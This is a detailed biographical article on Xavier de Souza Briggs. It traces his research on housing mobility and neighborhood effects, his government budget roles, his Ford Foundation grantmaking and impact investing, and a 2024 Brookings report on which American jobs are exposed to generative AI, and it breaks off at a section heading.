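# Xavier de Souza Briggs: his career in urban sociology, government and philanthropy, and his work on AI and jobs

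## Training and research on housing, neighborhoods and opportunity, to 2013

Xavier de Souza Briggs (born 1968) is an American sociologist and urban planner who has moved several times between universities, government and philanthropy. He taught public policy at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government from 1996 to 2004, and sociology and planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2005. He also worked at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) from 1998 to 2000 and the White House Office of Management and Budget from 2009 to 2011, and was a vice president of the Ford Foundation from 2014 to 2019. After a year as a visiting professor at New York University, he joined the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, in 2021. He is now a senior fellow in its cities and regions program, Brookings Metro, where he has written two reports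 on AI and American jobs, one of them with co-authors. His doctorate is in sociology and education, not economics, and his early research was on housing, neighborhoods and the people poor families know.

### Training and academic posts

Briggs's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists an engineering degree from Stanford University (1989), a Rotary scholarship at the Federal University of Bahia in Brazil (1990), a master's degree in public administration from Harvard (1993) and a PhD from Columbia University (1996). During these years he worked as a community planner in six low-income neighborhoods of the South Bronx, in New York City. He led a project team there that emphasized "equitable and sustainable investment" (Brookings, *Xavier de Souza Briggs*), and the American Planning Association gave the work its President's Award in 1996. The project tried to improve poor neighborhoods for the people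 already living in them, while his doctoral research followed families who left such neighborhoods.

Published accounts of his rank at MIT differ. According to his CV, MIT hired him as an associate professor in 2005 and gave him tenure in 2009. He became a full professor only in 2014, when he was already on leave at the Ford Foundation, and held that title until 2016. MIT News was therefore correct to call him an associate professor when it announced his move to Ford. The employment table in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Dr. Xavier Briggs* lists him as a professor from 2011 to 2013, but the dated list in the American Academy of Political and Social Science's *About Xavier de Souza Briggs* matches the CV. Both lists also end his Harvard appointment in 2004, though some biographies say 2005.

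### The Yonkers study

Briggs joined a team from several universities that began studying a public housing program in Yonkers, a city just north of New York City, in 1993. After a civil rights lawsuit, a federal court had ordered Yonkers to build public housing in small clusters in its largely white, middle-income neighborhoods, so that some families could leave the mostly minority, high-poverty southwest of the city. A lottery chose who would move. Planners call this kind of scheme a housing mobility program. Briggs led data collection in the field and helped design the questionnaires.

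Briggs (1997), in *Moving Up versus Moving Out*, explains why such a study had to ask about people's contacts as well as their addresses. Earlier scholars had proposed five ways better-off neighbors might affect poor families: peers spread habits, adults supervise children and serve as examples, neighbors compete for scarce places and jobs, people measure themselves against those around them, and richer areas support better schools and services. All but the last assume that neighbors have meaningful contact. Briggs called this assumption "heroic" for suburbs where newcomers and residents differed sharply in race and class. In some of the Yonkers sites, unmarried Black mothers and their children lived beside middle-income white retirees. Even in the 1950s Levittown suburbs, full of similar young families, the sociologist Herbert Gans had found that neighboring rarely reached beyond ten or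 twelve houses, whereas a census tract, which most statistical studies treat as a neighborhood, averages about 4,000 people.

The Yonkers questionnaires asked adults and adolescents to list the people they relied on. The researchers recorded whether each person was a close tie or an acquaintance, whether they lived in the old neighborhood or the new one, and what help they gave, such as job advice or emergency help. Briggs used the adolescents' answers in "Brown Kids in White Suburbs", a 1998 article that grew out of his dissertation. It compared two similar groups of low-income Black and Latino teenagers, those whose families had moved and those whose families had stayed.

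The article's lasting contribution is a distinction between two uses of personal ties. Social support is help with getting by, such as a small loan, child care or someone to confide in. Social leverage is help with getting ahead, such as a tip about a job or advice about college from someone who knows how admissions work. The same person can provide both, but often does not. Briggs found that the teenagers who moved had no less support than those who stayed, which answered a common worry that moving would isolate them. But they had no more leverage either, and were no more likely to report good sources of job information or school advice, although their new neighbors presumably had plenty of both. Teenagers with even one steadily employed adult among the people who mattered to them did report more leverage. That finding is a correlation, and these teenagers may differ from the rest in other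 ways. It also rests on what the teenagers believed they could obtain, not on jobs they got.

Other evidence from Yonkers helps to explain the result. Most parents who moved went back to the southwest at least twice a month, especially in the first two years, and almost all of those who attended church still did so there. Teenagers with records of delinquent behavior kept especially close ties with friends in the old neighborhood, which some of them thought had more "action". But after two years, according to the summary in *Reducing Racial Inequities in Health*, adults who had moved reported better health, higher employment and less use of welfare than those who had stayed. So moving seems to have improved households' circumstances fairly quickly without much changing their children's useful contacts.

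### The geography of opportunity

Briggs's work on Yonkers was part of wider research on the "geography of opportunity", the idea that where people live shapes their access to schools, jobs, safety and useful contacts. In a 1997 article, Briggs credited the framework to the urban researchers George Galster and Sean Killen. He did much to spread it through *The Geography of Opportunity* (2005), a collection he edited, with a foreword by the sociologist William Julius Wilson. The book came out of a project at Harvard and Brookings, and it won the Association of Collegiate Schools of Planning's award for best book in 2007.

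The book starts from two trends. The United States was becoming more diverse and more unequal, and its metropolitan areas were spreading outward in ways that encouraged upwardly mobile families to leave older communities. Segregation by race and income persisted through both, and the contributors argue that it will not fade without deliberate action. Meanwhile, housing had nearly vanished from national debate about social policy.

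Briggs divided the possible responses to segregation into two kinds. Governments can try to cure it by changing where people live, for instance through vouchers that help poor families rent in better-off areas. Or they can leave housing patterns as they are and make opportunity depend less on address, so that a child in a poor district can still attend a good school and a parent can still reach a good job. The first approach reaches only people who are able and willing to move, and the neighborhoods that receive them often resist. The second approach leaves segregation in place, along with the political isolation that tends to accompany it. Briggs thought Americans had not seriously tried either approach on any real scale. The federal government had, however, run one large test of the first.

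### Moving to Opportunity

Hopes for that test came from Chicago's Gautreaux program, which also grew out of a desegregation case. Public housing residents in the program used rent subsidies to move to the suburbs or other parts of the city. A survey found that 64 percent of the suburban movers had jobs afterward, compared with 51 percent of the city movers, and that the suburban movers' children were much more likely to go to college. Briggs pointed out the limits of this evidence in his 1997 article. The survey had no comparison group of people who stayed put, and the suburban jobs paid no more than the city ones.

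Congress authorized a proper experiment in 1992, and HUD launched it in 1994 as Moving to Opportunity (MTO). Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) report in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* that it enrolled 4,604 families with children in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York between 1994 and 1998. The families all lived in public or subsidized housing in census tracts where at least 40 percent of people were poor. Most were minority households headed by women, according to Kling, Liebman and Katz (2005) in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects*.

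HUD then randomly assigned the families to three groups. An experimental group received counseling to help them find a home and vouchers toward private rents. For the first year, they could use these vouchers only in tracts with a poverty rate below 10 percent. Another group received ordinary "Section 8" rent vouchers, usable anywhere. A control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing. Families with vouchers had four to six months to sign a lease, and many never did. Random assignment allowed researchers to attribute later differences between the groups to the vouchers rather than to the kind of family that chooses to move.

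In the early results, families who moved were safer, and adults' mental health improved markedly. Violent crime in the new areas was a quarter of the rate in the old ones, according to an MIT News report on the 2010 book *Moving to Opportunity*, by Briggs, Susan Popkin of the Urban Institute and John Goering of Baruch College. Girls benefited more than boys. But four to seven years after the start, the researchers found no significant effect on adults' employment, earnings or use of public assistance. Later evaluations found modest earnings gains only for some subgroups, such as younger working women. *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013) followed families for 10 to 15 years and again found gains in adult health, but little or no change in adults' economic position.

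In their book, Briggs, Popkin and Goering try to explain why safety improved and incomes did not. The MTO experiment had been part of the research portfolio Briggs managed at HUD, and from 2003 to 2009 he helped lead a follow-up study in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. Researchers on that study spent eight months in 2004 and 2005 visiting 39 families, and the book relies heavily on interviews.

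Part of the book's answer repeats the lesson of Yonkers. "Changing your neighborhood does not change your social world," Briggs told MIT News. Relatives in need still turned to the families who had left, and teenage boys went back to see old friends and got involved with gangs again. Girls gained more because the move freed them from the threat of sexual harassment and assault. The book's second explanation involves housing markets. The safer areas seldom had many jobs the parents could get, and rents in the five metropolitan areas rose so steeply that many families could not keep their new homes and drifted back to poor neighborhoods. In *Barriers to Opportunity*, Everett quotes Briggs on mothers in Los Angeles who got up at four in the morning, drove 25 miles to leave their children with a relative, and then drove 30 miles in another direction to an insecure job. Briggs and his co-authors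 still thought relocation worth offering as part of a broader program that would include help with finding jobs and judging schools.

Interviews of this kind can show how a family's plans failed, but they are weaker evidence of how much each obstacle mattered across all 4,604 families. In 2010 it was also too early to know how the youngest children would do as adults. Chetty and his co-authors, all economists, later studied this by linking the MTO records to federal tax returns up to 2012. They looked separately at children who were under 13, and eight on average, when HUD assigned their families to a group.

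| Group | Share of young children whose families used the voucher | Average neighborhood poverty rate until age 18 | Individual income in the mid-twenties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental voucher | 48% | 22 points below control, for those who used it | $3,477 above control, for those who used it |
| Section 8 voucher | 66% | 12 points below control, for those who used it | $1,723 above control, for those who used it |
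| Control | no voucher | 41% | $11,270 |

The income figures for the two voucher groups are estimates for children whose families used the voucher. In the experimental group, the average difference across all children whose families were offered the voucher was $1,624 a year. Only about half the families used it, so the effect on the children of those who did must have been about twice as large, which gives the $3,477 figure, a gain of 31 percent. The offer also raised college attendance between ages 18 and 20 by 2.5 percentage points, from 16.5 percent, and the girls were less likely to become single parents.

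For children who were 13 to 18 at the start, the estimates were mostly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Like earlier studies, Chetty and colleagues found no gain in earnings for adults. They suggest that moving does a fixed amount of harm by disrupting friendships and schooling, while its benefit grows with each year a child spends in the better area. If so, young children have enough years left for the benefit to outweigh the harm, but teenagers do not.

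There are two reasons for caution. First, children who moved younger also spent longer in the new neighborhood, so researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether the extra years helped or whether moving simply does less harm to small children. Second, researchers who split an experiment into enough subgroups will find some effect by luck. The second concern is weaker here because the economists had already predicted the age pattern from a separate study of more than five million families, and the results for young children remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of subgroups.

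The findings do not contradict the book's account of adults, but its broader conclusion, that better surroundings are not enough to lift people out of poverty, now needs to be qualified by age. Better neighborhoods raised the incomes of children who moved young, though only to about $14,700 a year in their mid-twenties. The projected lifetime gain of $302,000 per child assumes that the advantage lasts.

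The book's pessimism about boys also looks less well founded. Chetty and colleagues found gains for boys who moved young, for whom earlier studies had found little benefit. But Kessler and colleagues (2014), as *Leveraging the Social Determinants of Health* reports, found that boys in the low-poverty voucher group who had been eight or younger at the start had 2.2 times the control group's odds of depression as teenagers. The two studies cover overlapping ages, and both results may be true, because a move can make adolescence harder for a boy and still leave him earning more at 25.

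High rents, however, become more important, because if the benefit builds up year by year, a family that loses its lease loses part of it. The emphasis on parents' job contacts probably directed attention to the wrong generation. Briggs had written in 1997 that for young movers the real "move to opportunity" might lie more in better schools, policing and youth services than in jobs. The tax data fit that guess, although they cannot show which of these made the difference. Brookings' *Neighborhoods matter for opportunity* uses both halves of Briggs's earlier choice. It recommends aiming mobility programs at families with young children, finding other ways to raise the incomes of poor adults, and improving poor neighborhoods directly.

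### Civic capacity

Improving a neighborhood directly is largely a political task. Public agencies, employers and residents who may distrust one another have to agree on a plan and stay with it for years. In *Democracy as Problem Solving*, Briggs (2008) asks why some communities manage this and others do not. He calls this ability civic capacity, which he defines as "the capacity to create and sustain smart collective action". It consists of learning together what the problem is and what might solve it, and bargaining over who gives up what. Briggs thought scholars of local democracy had paid too much attention to fair procedure or to who holds power, and too little to whether anything got done.

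The book compares six places in pairs, one American and one foreign for each problem. For urban growth, it pairs a campaign against sprawl in Utah with slum redevelopment in Mumbai. Briggs describes the Mumbai case as a "grassroots-to-grasstops dynamic", in which street-level organizations built working relations with people at the top of government and finance. An alliance there worked with partners including the World Bank and Citibank, and over the years it alternated between open deliberation and hard private bargaining. Briggs defends the private bargaining, arguing that some deals need a degree of informality and that full transparency at every step can give a veto to anyone who wants to grandstand.

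Reviewing the book in the journal *Mobilization*, Caroline Lee (2010) admired Briggs for following his cases into implementation, since most studies of collaboration stop when the partners sign an agreement. But she thought he was too trusting of powerful partners. The grassroots groups that succeed in his cases are willing to make concessions and work alongside government and business, which some readers will see as co-optation. Lee also argued that radical groups, which Briggs treats as ineffective, may be the reason elites agree to deal with moderate ones. The objection is serious, and the case studies cannot settle it, because Briggs chose the six places to develop a theory rather than test one. They show that such bargains can produce results, but not how often poorer residents get less from them than they might have won by holding out.

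## Government budgets and Ford Foundation grantmaking, 1998 to 2019

Local bargains of this kind depend partly on federal money and rules. Briggs had worked on both at HUD before he wrote the book. A few months after it came out, he returned to Washington to oversee the budgets of HUD and five other departments. From 2014 to 2019 he helped direct the Ford Foundation's grants and investments, where he broadened his focus on where people live to include the kind of work they do.

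### Research at HUD

President Clinton appointed Briggs deputy assistant secretary for research at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in February 1998. By the end of the year he headed its research office as acting assistant secretary for policy development and research. He was on a two-year leave from Harvard. According to Briggs's CV, he managed more than 150 people and about $50 million a year in research, and rewrote the performance plan that HUD sends to Congress each year.

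In a late 1998 interview with HUD's newsletter *Recent Research Results*, Briggs described three kinds of work: diagnosing housing problems, evaluating programs, and paying for new practices that the office could then spread. He compared the last to agricultural extension, the system that brings research findings to farmers. He also wanted to study problems that HUD had no program for yet, and to put the office's reports online for free.

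The research budget covered Moving to Opportunity and two other large social experiments, Bridges to Work and Jobs-Plus, which tried to connect inner-city and public housing residents to jobs across their region. HUD was therefore testing both responses to segregation that Briggs later set out in *The Geography of Opportunity*.

### The budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the part of the president's staff that assembles the federal budget and checks agencies' plans against the president's policies. It has about 500 employees, mostly civil servants. In December 2008 the chief of staff to Peter Orszag, OMB's incoming director, called Briggs about a vacancy. Briggs said in Shelterforce's *Interview #158 Fall 2009* (2009) that he had not thought of OMB as a place to work. The post had been empty since September, according to Government Executive's *New OMB Associate Director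 for General Government Programs* (2009), whose writer had "no idea" how Briggs would apply a background in community problem-solving to departmental budgets.

Briggs became a program associate director, a political appointee who oversees policy, budget and management for a group of agencies. *The Office of Management and Budget* (Anderson, Breul and colleagues, 2024), a guide by former OMB staff, describes the job. Five of these appointees divide the budget among them, each with an office of 30 to 60 civil servants. Agencies submit their requests in September. The civil servants analyze them and report problems to their superiors, and the program associate director decides what fits the president's priorities. Very few of these decisions go to OMB's director or deputy director. The president is supposed to send the finished budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, and Congress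 then decides what to fund.

The same office also reviews agencies' draft regulations, their testimony to Congress and much of their correspondence. This constant work may be one reason program associate directors tend to leave sooner than other political appointees. Briggs stayed from January 2009 to August 2011.

At the Office of Management and Budget, Briggs was one of several program associate directors, who ranked below the director and two deputies. Anderson and colleagues describe the position as the "lowest level political appointee at OMB". Many biographies shorten his title to "associate director of the Office of Management and Budget", which can suggest that he was second or third in command. A staff list from after his departure, in vLex's *Office of Administration*, gives the full title as "Associate Director for General Government Programs" and names several other associate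 directors.

The job also had more influence than its rank suggests, because few officials can affect so many agencies at once. Briggs covered the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, Justice, Transportation and the Treasury, as well as smaller bodies such as the Small Business Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Postal Service. According to his CV, the portfolio had about $225 billion in discretionary funding, which Congress sets each year, and he had a staff of about 65. The Ford Foundation later described his portfolio as "roughly half" of the cabinet agencies, though he covered six of the fifteen departments.

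Briggs told Shelterforce, a magazine about community development, that OMB could "nudge" agencies that were slow to coordinate or reform. He expected growing pressure to show "concrete outcomes" from federal spending, not only the number of people served. He applied the same standard to community development corporations, the neighborhood nonprofits that build housing and run local services. He said their flexibility was a strength, but outsiders had trouble seeing what they did well, and a more specialized group might do a given task better. He urged them to gather evidence of their results in areas such as health, clean energy and poverty. He also warned that the success of many federal programs depends on what states and cities decide, a point close to the argument of his book on civic capacity.

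The record indicates that Briggs oversaw HUD's budget and publicly pressed for evidence of results, but not that any particular housing or evaluation policy was his. According to AAPSS, he expanded funding for research on whether policies work and "led key developments in public and low-income housing", but that statement covers his time at HUD and OMB together and names no program, amount or year. His CV lists his responsibilities at OMB but not the decisions he made there. His role is hard to identify partly because OMB's work reaches the public as the president's budget.

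### Ford's turn to inequality

The Ford Foundation paid for the Yonkers research in the 1990s, and Briggs advised the foundation on local economic development in 2012 and 2013. He joined it as a vice president in January 2014, when Darren Walker, its president since 2013, was rebuilding its leadership. In an August 2018 interview, *In All Its Forms*, Briggs told Inside Philanthropy that before joining he had been "a critical friend of philanthropy from afar".

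He began as vice president for Economic Opportunity and Assets. Habitat III's conference biography, *Xavier Briggs*, lists him as vice president for Economic Opportunity and Markets, and by 2018 the division was called Inclusive Economies and Markets. Sources differ on when he moved to US programs. A biography from the IBM Center for the Business of Government lists him in that role on a page dated February 28, 2018. But Inside Philanthropy still used the older title that August, and both his CV and AAPSS date the move to 2019. The later date is more likely, since the 2018 date may only be when someone created the page.

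In his earlier role, Briggs oversaw about $87 million a year in grants from headquarters and another $45 million from offices in Asia. In 2019, after his last move, he had a grant budget of about $300 million and some 85 staff. That year the Ford Foundation named Maria Torres-Springer, then New York City's housing commissioner, as his successor, and he planned to leave at the end of the year. Ford later provided funding for his 2026 report on AI and work.

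Walker and his colleagues decided in 2014 to concentrate the foundation's work on inequality. They asked its 11 offices how inequality appeared in each region and what caused it. Walker wrote in a Ford Foundation statement that the symptoms varied but five underlying causes came up everywhere. The foundation called these the "drivers" of inequality. They include cultural narratives that undermine fairness, failure to invest in public goods such as education, and unfair economic rules, according to the foundation's page *Challenging inequality*. According to Briggs's CV, he developed the analysis in 2015. But Walker credited the regional teams, and Briggs told Inside Philanthropy that "we" developed it, so he probably led a joint effort.

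The framework led Ford to put more money into changing policy and building political movements. Since the mid-1990s, one of its main approaches to poverty in the United States had been to help Black and Latino households build savings and other assets. The housing crash and the 2008 financial crisis undid much of that work, and Inside Philanthropy reported that the racial wealth gap was larger in 2018 than twenty years earlier. Briggs handled what the foundation called direct drivers, such as labor rules and housing costs, while colleagues handled indirect ones, such as restrictions on voting.

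Briggs brought his earlier ideas about housing to his work at Ford. He said in the same interview that zoning "was always about the creation of exclusivity", and complained that affordable housing advocates had not yet become an effective movement. Ford supported both helping poor families move and investing in the places where they already lived.

Even after the restructuring, Ford made grants to more than 1,000 organizations in a year, across seven program areas. Inside Philanthropy doubted that Ford could have a decisive effect on any one problem while spreading its money so widely, and Walker had conceded in a public letter that Ford was still trying to do too much.

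### Investing the endowment

US foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, and most invest the other 95 percent purely for profit. Walker argued in the Ford Foundation's *Unleashing the power of endowments* (2017) that philanthropy should start using that larger share for social purposes too. Ford had made low-interest loans and equity investments for social purposes since 1968, but it had funded them from its grant money. Mission-related investments use the endowment itself and aim for both a financial return and a social benefit.

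| | Grant | Program-related investment | Mission-related investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | Annual spending | Annual spending | Endowment |
| Form at Ford | Gift | Loan or equity investment | Stake in an investment fund |
| Main test | Charitable purpose | Charitable purpose | Prudent investment that also fits the mission |
| Financial return | None | May be too low for the risk | Commercial rate for the risk |

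On April 5, 2017, the Ford Foundation committed up to $1 billion of its $12 billion endowment, about 8 percent, to mission-related investments, which it planned to phase in over ten years. It described this as the largest such commitment by a private foundation (Ford Foundation, 2017). Briggs supervised the investment team and, according to his CV, led the program's development and launch. He said at the time that the money would go to established funds, not individual companies.

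Some of Ford's leaders had resisted the program. Trustees told Walker, "We are not doing this," according to ImpactAlpha's *Ford Foundation's Darren Walker takes on opponents of impact investing*, and the chief investment officer declined to run it. That is why the team reported to Briggs, who ran a grantmaking division. Institutional Investor's *With Impact Strategy, Ford Foundation Courts Controversy* noted this arrangement when the program began. A board committee had to approve every investment and could suspend the program.

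The trustees set no target for returns. But staff used an informal threshold of 7 percent a year, enough to cover the required 5 percent spending plus inflation, according to the Ford Foundation's *Transformative Capital*. The first two areas of investment were affordable housing in the United States and financial services for poor people in developing countries. Briggs said in 2018 that housing made up most of the portfolio.

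By June 30, 2019, a little more than a fifth of the way through the ten years, Ford had approved $129 million for ten funds, or 12.9 percent of the commitment. The housing investments covered 54 properties with 13,350 homes, 10,013 of them affordable or "workforce" housing, a term for homes that people on moderate wages can afford. These figures count homes in the properties. The number that exist or stayed affordable because of Ford could be much smaller, since the strategy was mainly to preserve existing rental housing. Some of the housing funds had already paid out cash, but private funds of this kind run for 10 to 12 years, so it was too early in 2019 to judge their overall returns.

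Larry Kramer, president of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, was the best-known critic of such investing. In an essay for Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Impact investing and large foundations*, he argued that very large endowments can hire the best fund managers and so earn more than the market average. For them, even a mission-related investment that earns a normal return leaves less money for grants. Kramer thought a large foundation should ask whether the investment does more good than those lost grants would have done. He did not object to smaller endowments choosing socially useful funds, as long as their returns did not suffer.

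The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Foundation's Leader Makes a Case Against Impact Investing* (2019) reported that Hewlett's endowment had returned 9.8 percent a year over five years. If Ford could have earned that much on $1 billion but earned 7 percent instead, it would give up roughly $28 million a year, or about 5 percent of its annual grants. On the $129 million it had approved by mid-2019, the loss would be less than $4 million a year. Walker's assurance that the program would have little or no effect on grants was reasonable at that scale, though lost returns compound over time.

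Kramer also thought the investments added nothing, because ordinary investors will fund projects that offer a market return anyway. This objection is harder for Ford to answer, because it chose affordable rental housing partly for returns that stay steady even in downturns, and those attract other investors too. The Chronicle's reporter, Marc Gunther, replied that extra money still lowers the cost of capital for the projects it funds. That is correct in principle, but $129 million can have had only a small effect on the cost of financing rental housing nationally.

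Ford's answer relied more on its influence over others. When Kramer and Walker debated at a conference of foundation investors, Walker called the $1 billion a first step and a moral imperative, according to ImpactAlpha's *Talking system-change and impact investing at Mission Investors Exchange*. Ford calculated that if every US foundation invested 8 percent of its assets this way, the total would be $72 billion. Kramer replied that even all foundation money would not change the market economy. Briggs seemed partly to agree that foundations' money was not enough. In 2018 he saw signs that Ford had "emboldened others in philanthropy", but he also looked to pension funds, which he said were much bolder in Europe. The Chronicle found in January 2019 that most big foundations had still not followed Ford.

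### The Future of Work(ers) program

Ford's trustees later approved funds that invest in companies with good jobs. Briggs already oversaw a grant program focused on job quality, called Future of Work(ers), and through it he came to work on AI. The Ford Foundation's *Future of Work(ers)* lists AI, robotics and big data among the forces moving jobs between industries and changing the tasks within them. It distinguishes technology that replaces human labor (automation) from technology that helps people do their work (augmentation), and argues that the outcome depends on laws, business practices and strong worker organizations.

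The program aimed to give workers more power over the terms of their jobs. It did not fund job training or skill-building, which are common responses to technological change, or research on technology unconnected to workers. A later statement, in the Ford Foundation's *U.S. and international strategy*, called for equal labor protections for all workers, whatever their status, and a role for workers in shaping policy.

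The grants went to groups that organize or represent people traditional unions seldom reach. Major recipients included the National Domestic Workers Alliance, the National Employment Law Project and the Restaurant Opportunities Center, on whose national board Briggs had served in 2008 and 2009. Inside Philanthropy called Ford by far the most important backer of this new labor movement, since few other foundations would support groups in direct conflict with employers. It reported that the groups had won higher minimum wages and paid family leave in some places, but did not measure how much Ford's money had contributed.

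Walker, rather than Briggs, wrote Ford's main public statement on AI and work in this period. In *On the Future of Work(ers)*, an essay on the Ford Foundation's website dated October 1, Walker (2018) warned that AI, automation and decisions made by algorithms would change labor markets rapidly. But he objected to treating technology as the whole problem or its effects as inevitable. He also blamed weak collective bargaining, a lack of paid leave and companies putting shareholders first. He wanted workers' say over decisions about their jobs to be central to the debate. He called universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, a "one-dimensional" solution because it assumes that work will disappear.

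"The American economy has been the biggest creator of bad jobs lately," Briggs told Inside Philanthropy that year, without giving figures. He pointed out that some sectors had never had unions, and that many workers in them were low-income women. Domestic workers were especially vulnerable because they had no shared workplace to organize in. He said that labor laws "weren't drawn up to handle things like Uber", referring to gig work, in which people take short jobs through an app. Still, he wanted to work with entrepreneurs and investors who were open to workers' rights.

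The sentence about AI in that interview quotes Walker. Briggs is reported as saying only that Ford was working with many partners on how to preserve meaningful work. He was concerned that workers without unions or adequate legal protection had little say over their jobs, whatever technology their employers used. Ford's grantees had by then made gains in pay and leave, but it was still unclear whether such groups could also influence how employers introduced new technology.

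## The 2024 report on generative AI and American workers

Briggs joined Brookings in 2021, after his year at New York University. According to his Brookings profile, much of his early work there concerned large federal investments. He urged governments to involve communities and to choose "shovel-worthy" infrastructure, not just "shovel-ready" projects that could start at once. He studied how federal support for industry could produce good jobs, and promoted "equity scoring", which estimates how a proposed policy would affect different groups. He also co-founded What Works Plus, a group of philanthropic donors interested in these investments.

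On October 10, 2024, Briggs published his first report on AI, *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder et al., 2024), with Molly Kinder, Mark Muro and Sifan Liu. They estimated which American jobs could be affected by generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request) and asked how workers might gain from it. They drew on a Brookings workshop with more than 30 experts. The four focused on the risk to people's livelihoods because other researchers were already studying bias and surveillance at work.

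### How the report measures exposure

The estimates rest on data from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had devised a way to rate jobs task by task. They started from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists what people do in 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks in all. For each task, a rater judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time needed by at least half without lowering the quality. The rater then chose one of three labels:

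- E0, no exposure: the model would not save that much time, or would make the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT would be enough.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chatbot alone would not be enough, but a program built on it could be, such as one that searches a company's own files.

The raters were people and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the technology well but came from few of the occupations they were judging. They chose the same label as GPT-4 about two-thirds of the time.

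To turn labels into a score for an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues added the share of tasks labeled E1 to half the share labeled E2:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

They gave E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to build and pay for the extra software. Tasks that O*NET marks as core count twice as much as those it marks as supplemental. Kinder and colleagues used this midrange score for all 1,016 occupations.

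As an invented example of how the formula works, suppose an events assistant has ten tasks, six core and four supplemental, and the raters label them as follows.

| Label | Core tasks (weight 2) | Supplemental tasks (weight 1) | Total weight | Share of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 31% |
| E2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 44% |
| E0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25% |

The occupation's exposure is 31 percent plus half of 44 percent, or 53 percent. Every events assistant in the country would then count as a worker with at least half of their tasks exposed, although a chatbot alone would speed up less than a third of the job. This would include an assistant who spends most of the week setting up chairs, because the score is calculated for the whole occupation rather than for each person.

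The half weight for E2 is a judgment, and the headline figures depend heavily on it.

| How researchers count tasks that need added software | Whose ratings | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | People, in Eloundou and colleagues | 3% |
| Half | People, in Eloundou and colleagues | 19% |
| Half | OpenAI's data, in Kinder and colleagues | more than 30% |
| In full | People, in Eloundou and colleagues | up to 49% |

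The later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, gave just as wide a range. It estimated the share of jobs with more than half their tasks affected at 1.8 percent for simple chatbots and just over 46 percent with added software.

The two middle rows of the table use the same formula but give very different results, probably because Eloundou and colleagues based their headline figure on human ratings, while the Brookings team appears to have used GPT-4's, which it names as the source of its figures on men and women. The average occupation scored 34 percent in GPT-4's ratings and 30 percent in the human ratings. This small gap matters because many jobs are close to the 50 percent threshold. Occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, which employ about 72 million people, averaged 47 percent in the human ratings and 51 percent in GPT-4's. The results are closer at the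 lower threshold of at least a tenth of tasks, which 80 percent of workers meet in the OpenAI paper and 85 percent in the Brookings report.

### Who is most exposed

Earlier computer technology mostly replaced routine work and helped people whose jobs required judgment or creativity. Generative AI can write, program and analyze, so it can affect many jobs that experts had recently considered safe. Kinder and colleagues found the highest exposure in computing, business and finance, engineering, law and office support, and the lowest in manual work. Nurses and elementary school teachers fell in between, with large time savings possible on about a third of their tasks. AI could help a nurse keep records, for example, but not insert an IV line.

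In the Brookings analysis, 36 percent of women worked in occupations highly exposed to generative AI, compared with 25 percent of men, because women hold more office jobs, both with and without degree requirements. Briggs and his coauthors worried most about the nearly 19 million people in office and administrative support, most of them women. Jobs such as bookkeeper, payroll clerk and legal secretary have long offered women without a college degree decent pay and some chance of promotion. If those jobs disappear, many of these women may have to take less secure work for lower pay.

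An exposure score does not distinguish automation from augmentation. To get a rough idea of where automation was more likely, the authors also used OpenAI's estimates of how likely GPT-4 was to complete each task without human oversight. They classed tasks that scored high on both measures as "more likely to automate". Five groups of occupations had many such tasks, including office support, which stood out for its size.

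Even with this second measure, it is hard to separate augmentation from automation. A tool that finds a programmer's errors augments the programmer's work, but if it lets four people do the work of five, the employer may not need the fifth. According to the report, what first looks like augmentation may end in job losses. The report also discusses possible "de-skilling". If AI lets a beginner write a grant application as good as an expert's, the beginner gains, but the expert's skill loses some of its value.

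### The great mismatch

Kinder and colleagues then asked how much say exposed workers have in how employers use AI. They found that the industries most exposed to generative AI are among the least unionized, and called this the "great mismatch". In 2023, 10 percent of American workers and 6 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union. In finance, where exposure is high, unions represented only 1 percent of workers. Education was the main exception, with medium exposure and much stronger unions.

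Some of this mismatch arises because only 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to unions, so most private industries have few union members, whatever their exposure to AI. Restaurant and domestic workers also have little union protection, and AI threatens them less, but they have other organizations, including some that Ford supported while Briggs was there. According to the report, bookkeepers have no equivalent of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, and legal secretaries have had no campaign like the "Fight for 15" for a higher minimum wage. The lack of any such group supports the report's argument more strongly than the union figures alone.

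The report's main example of worker voice is the Hollywood writers' strike. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) describes the writers' fear that a studio could have AI produce a first draft from its old scripts and then hire a writer only to fix it. The minimum fee for rewriting a film script is just over a quarter of the fee for an original one, so writers could keep working and still lose most of their income. After a five-month strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that lets writers decide whether and how to use generative AI and gives them full credit and pay even if AI is involved.

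The contract shows that organized workers can set terms for using a new technology without banning it. But the guild had advantages that few office workers share. It already represented about 11,500 writers and bargained with all the major studios at once, so no studio could undercut the others by refusing the terms. A bank's payroll clerks would first have to form a union, then usually negotiate with that bank alone.

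### Three priorities and an election essay

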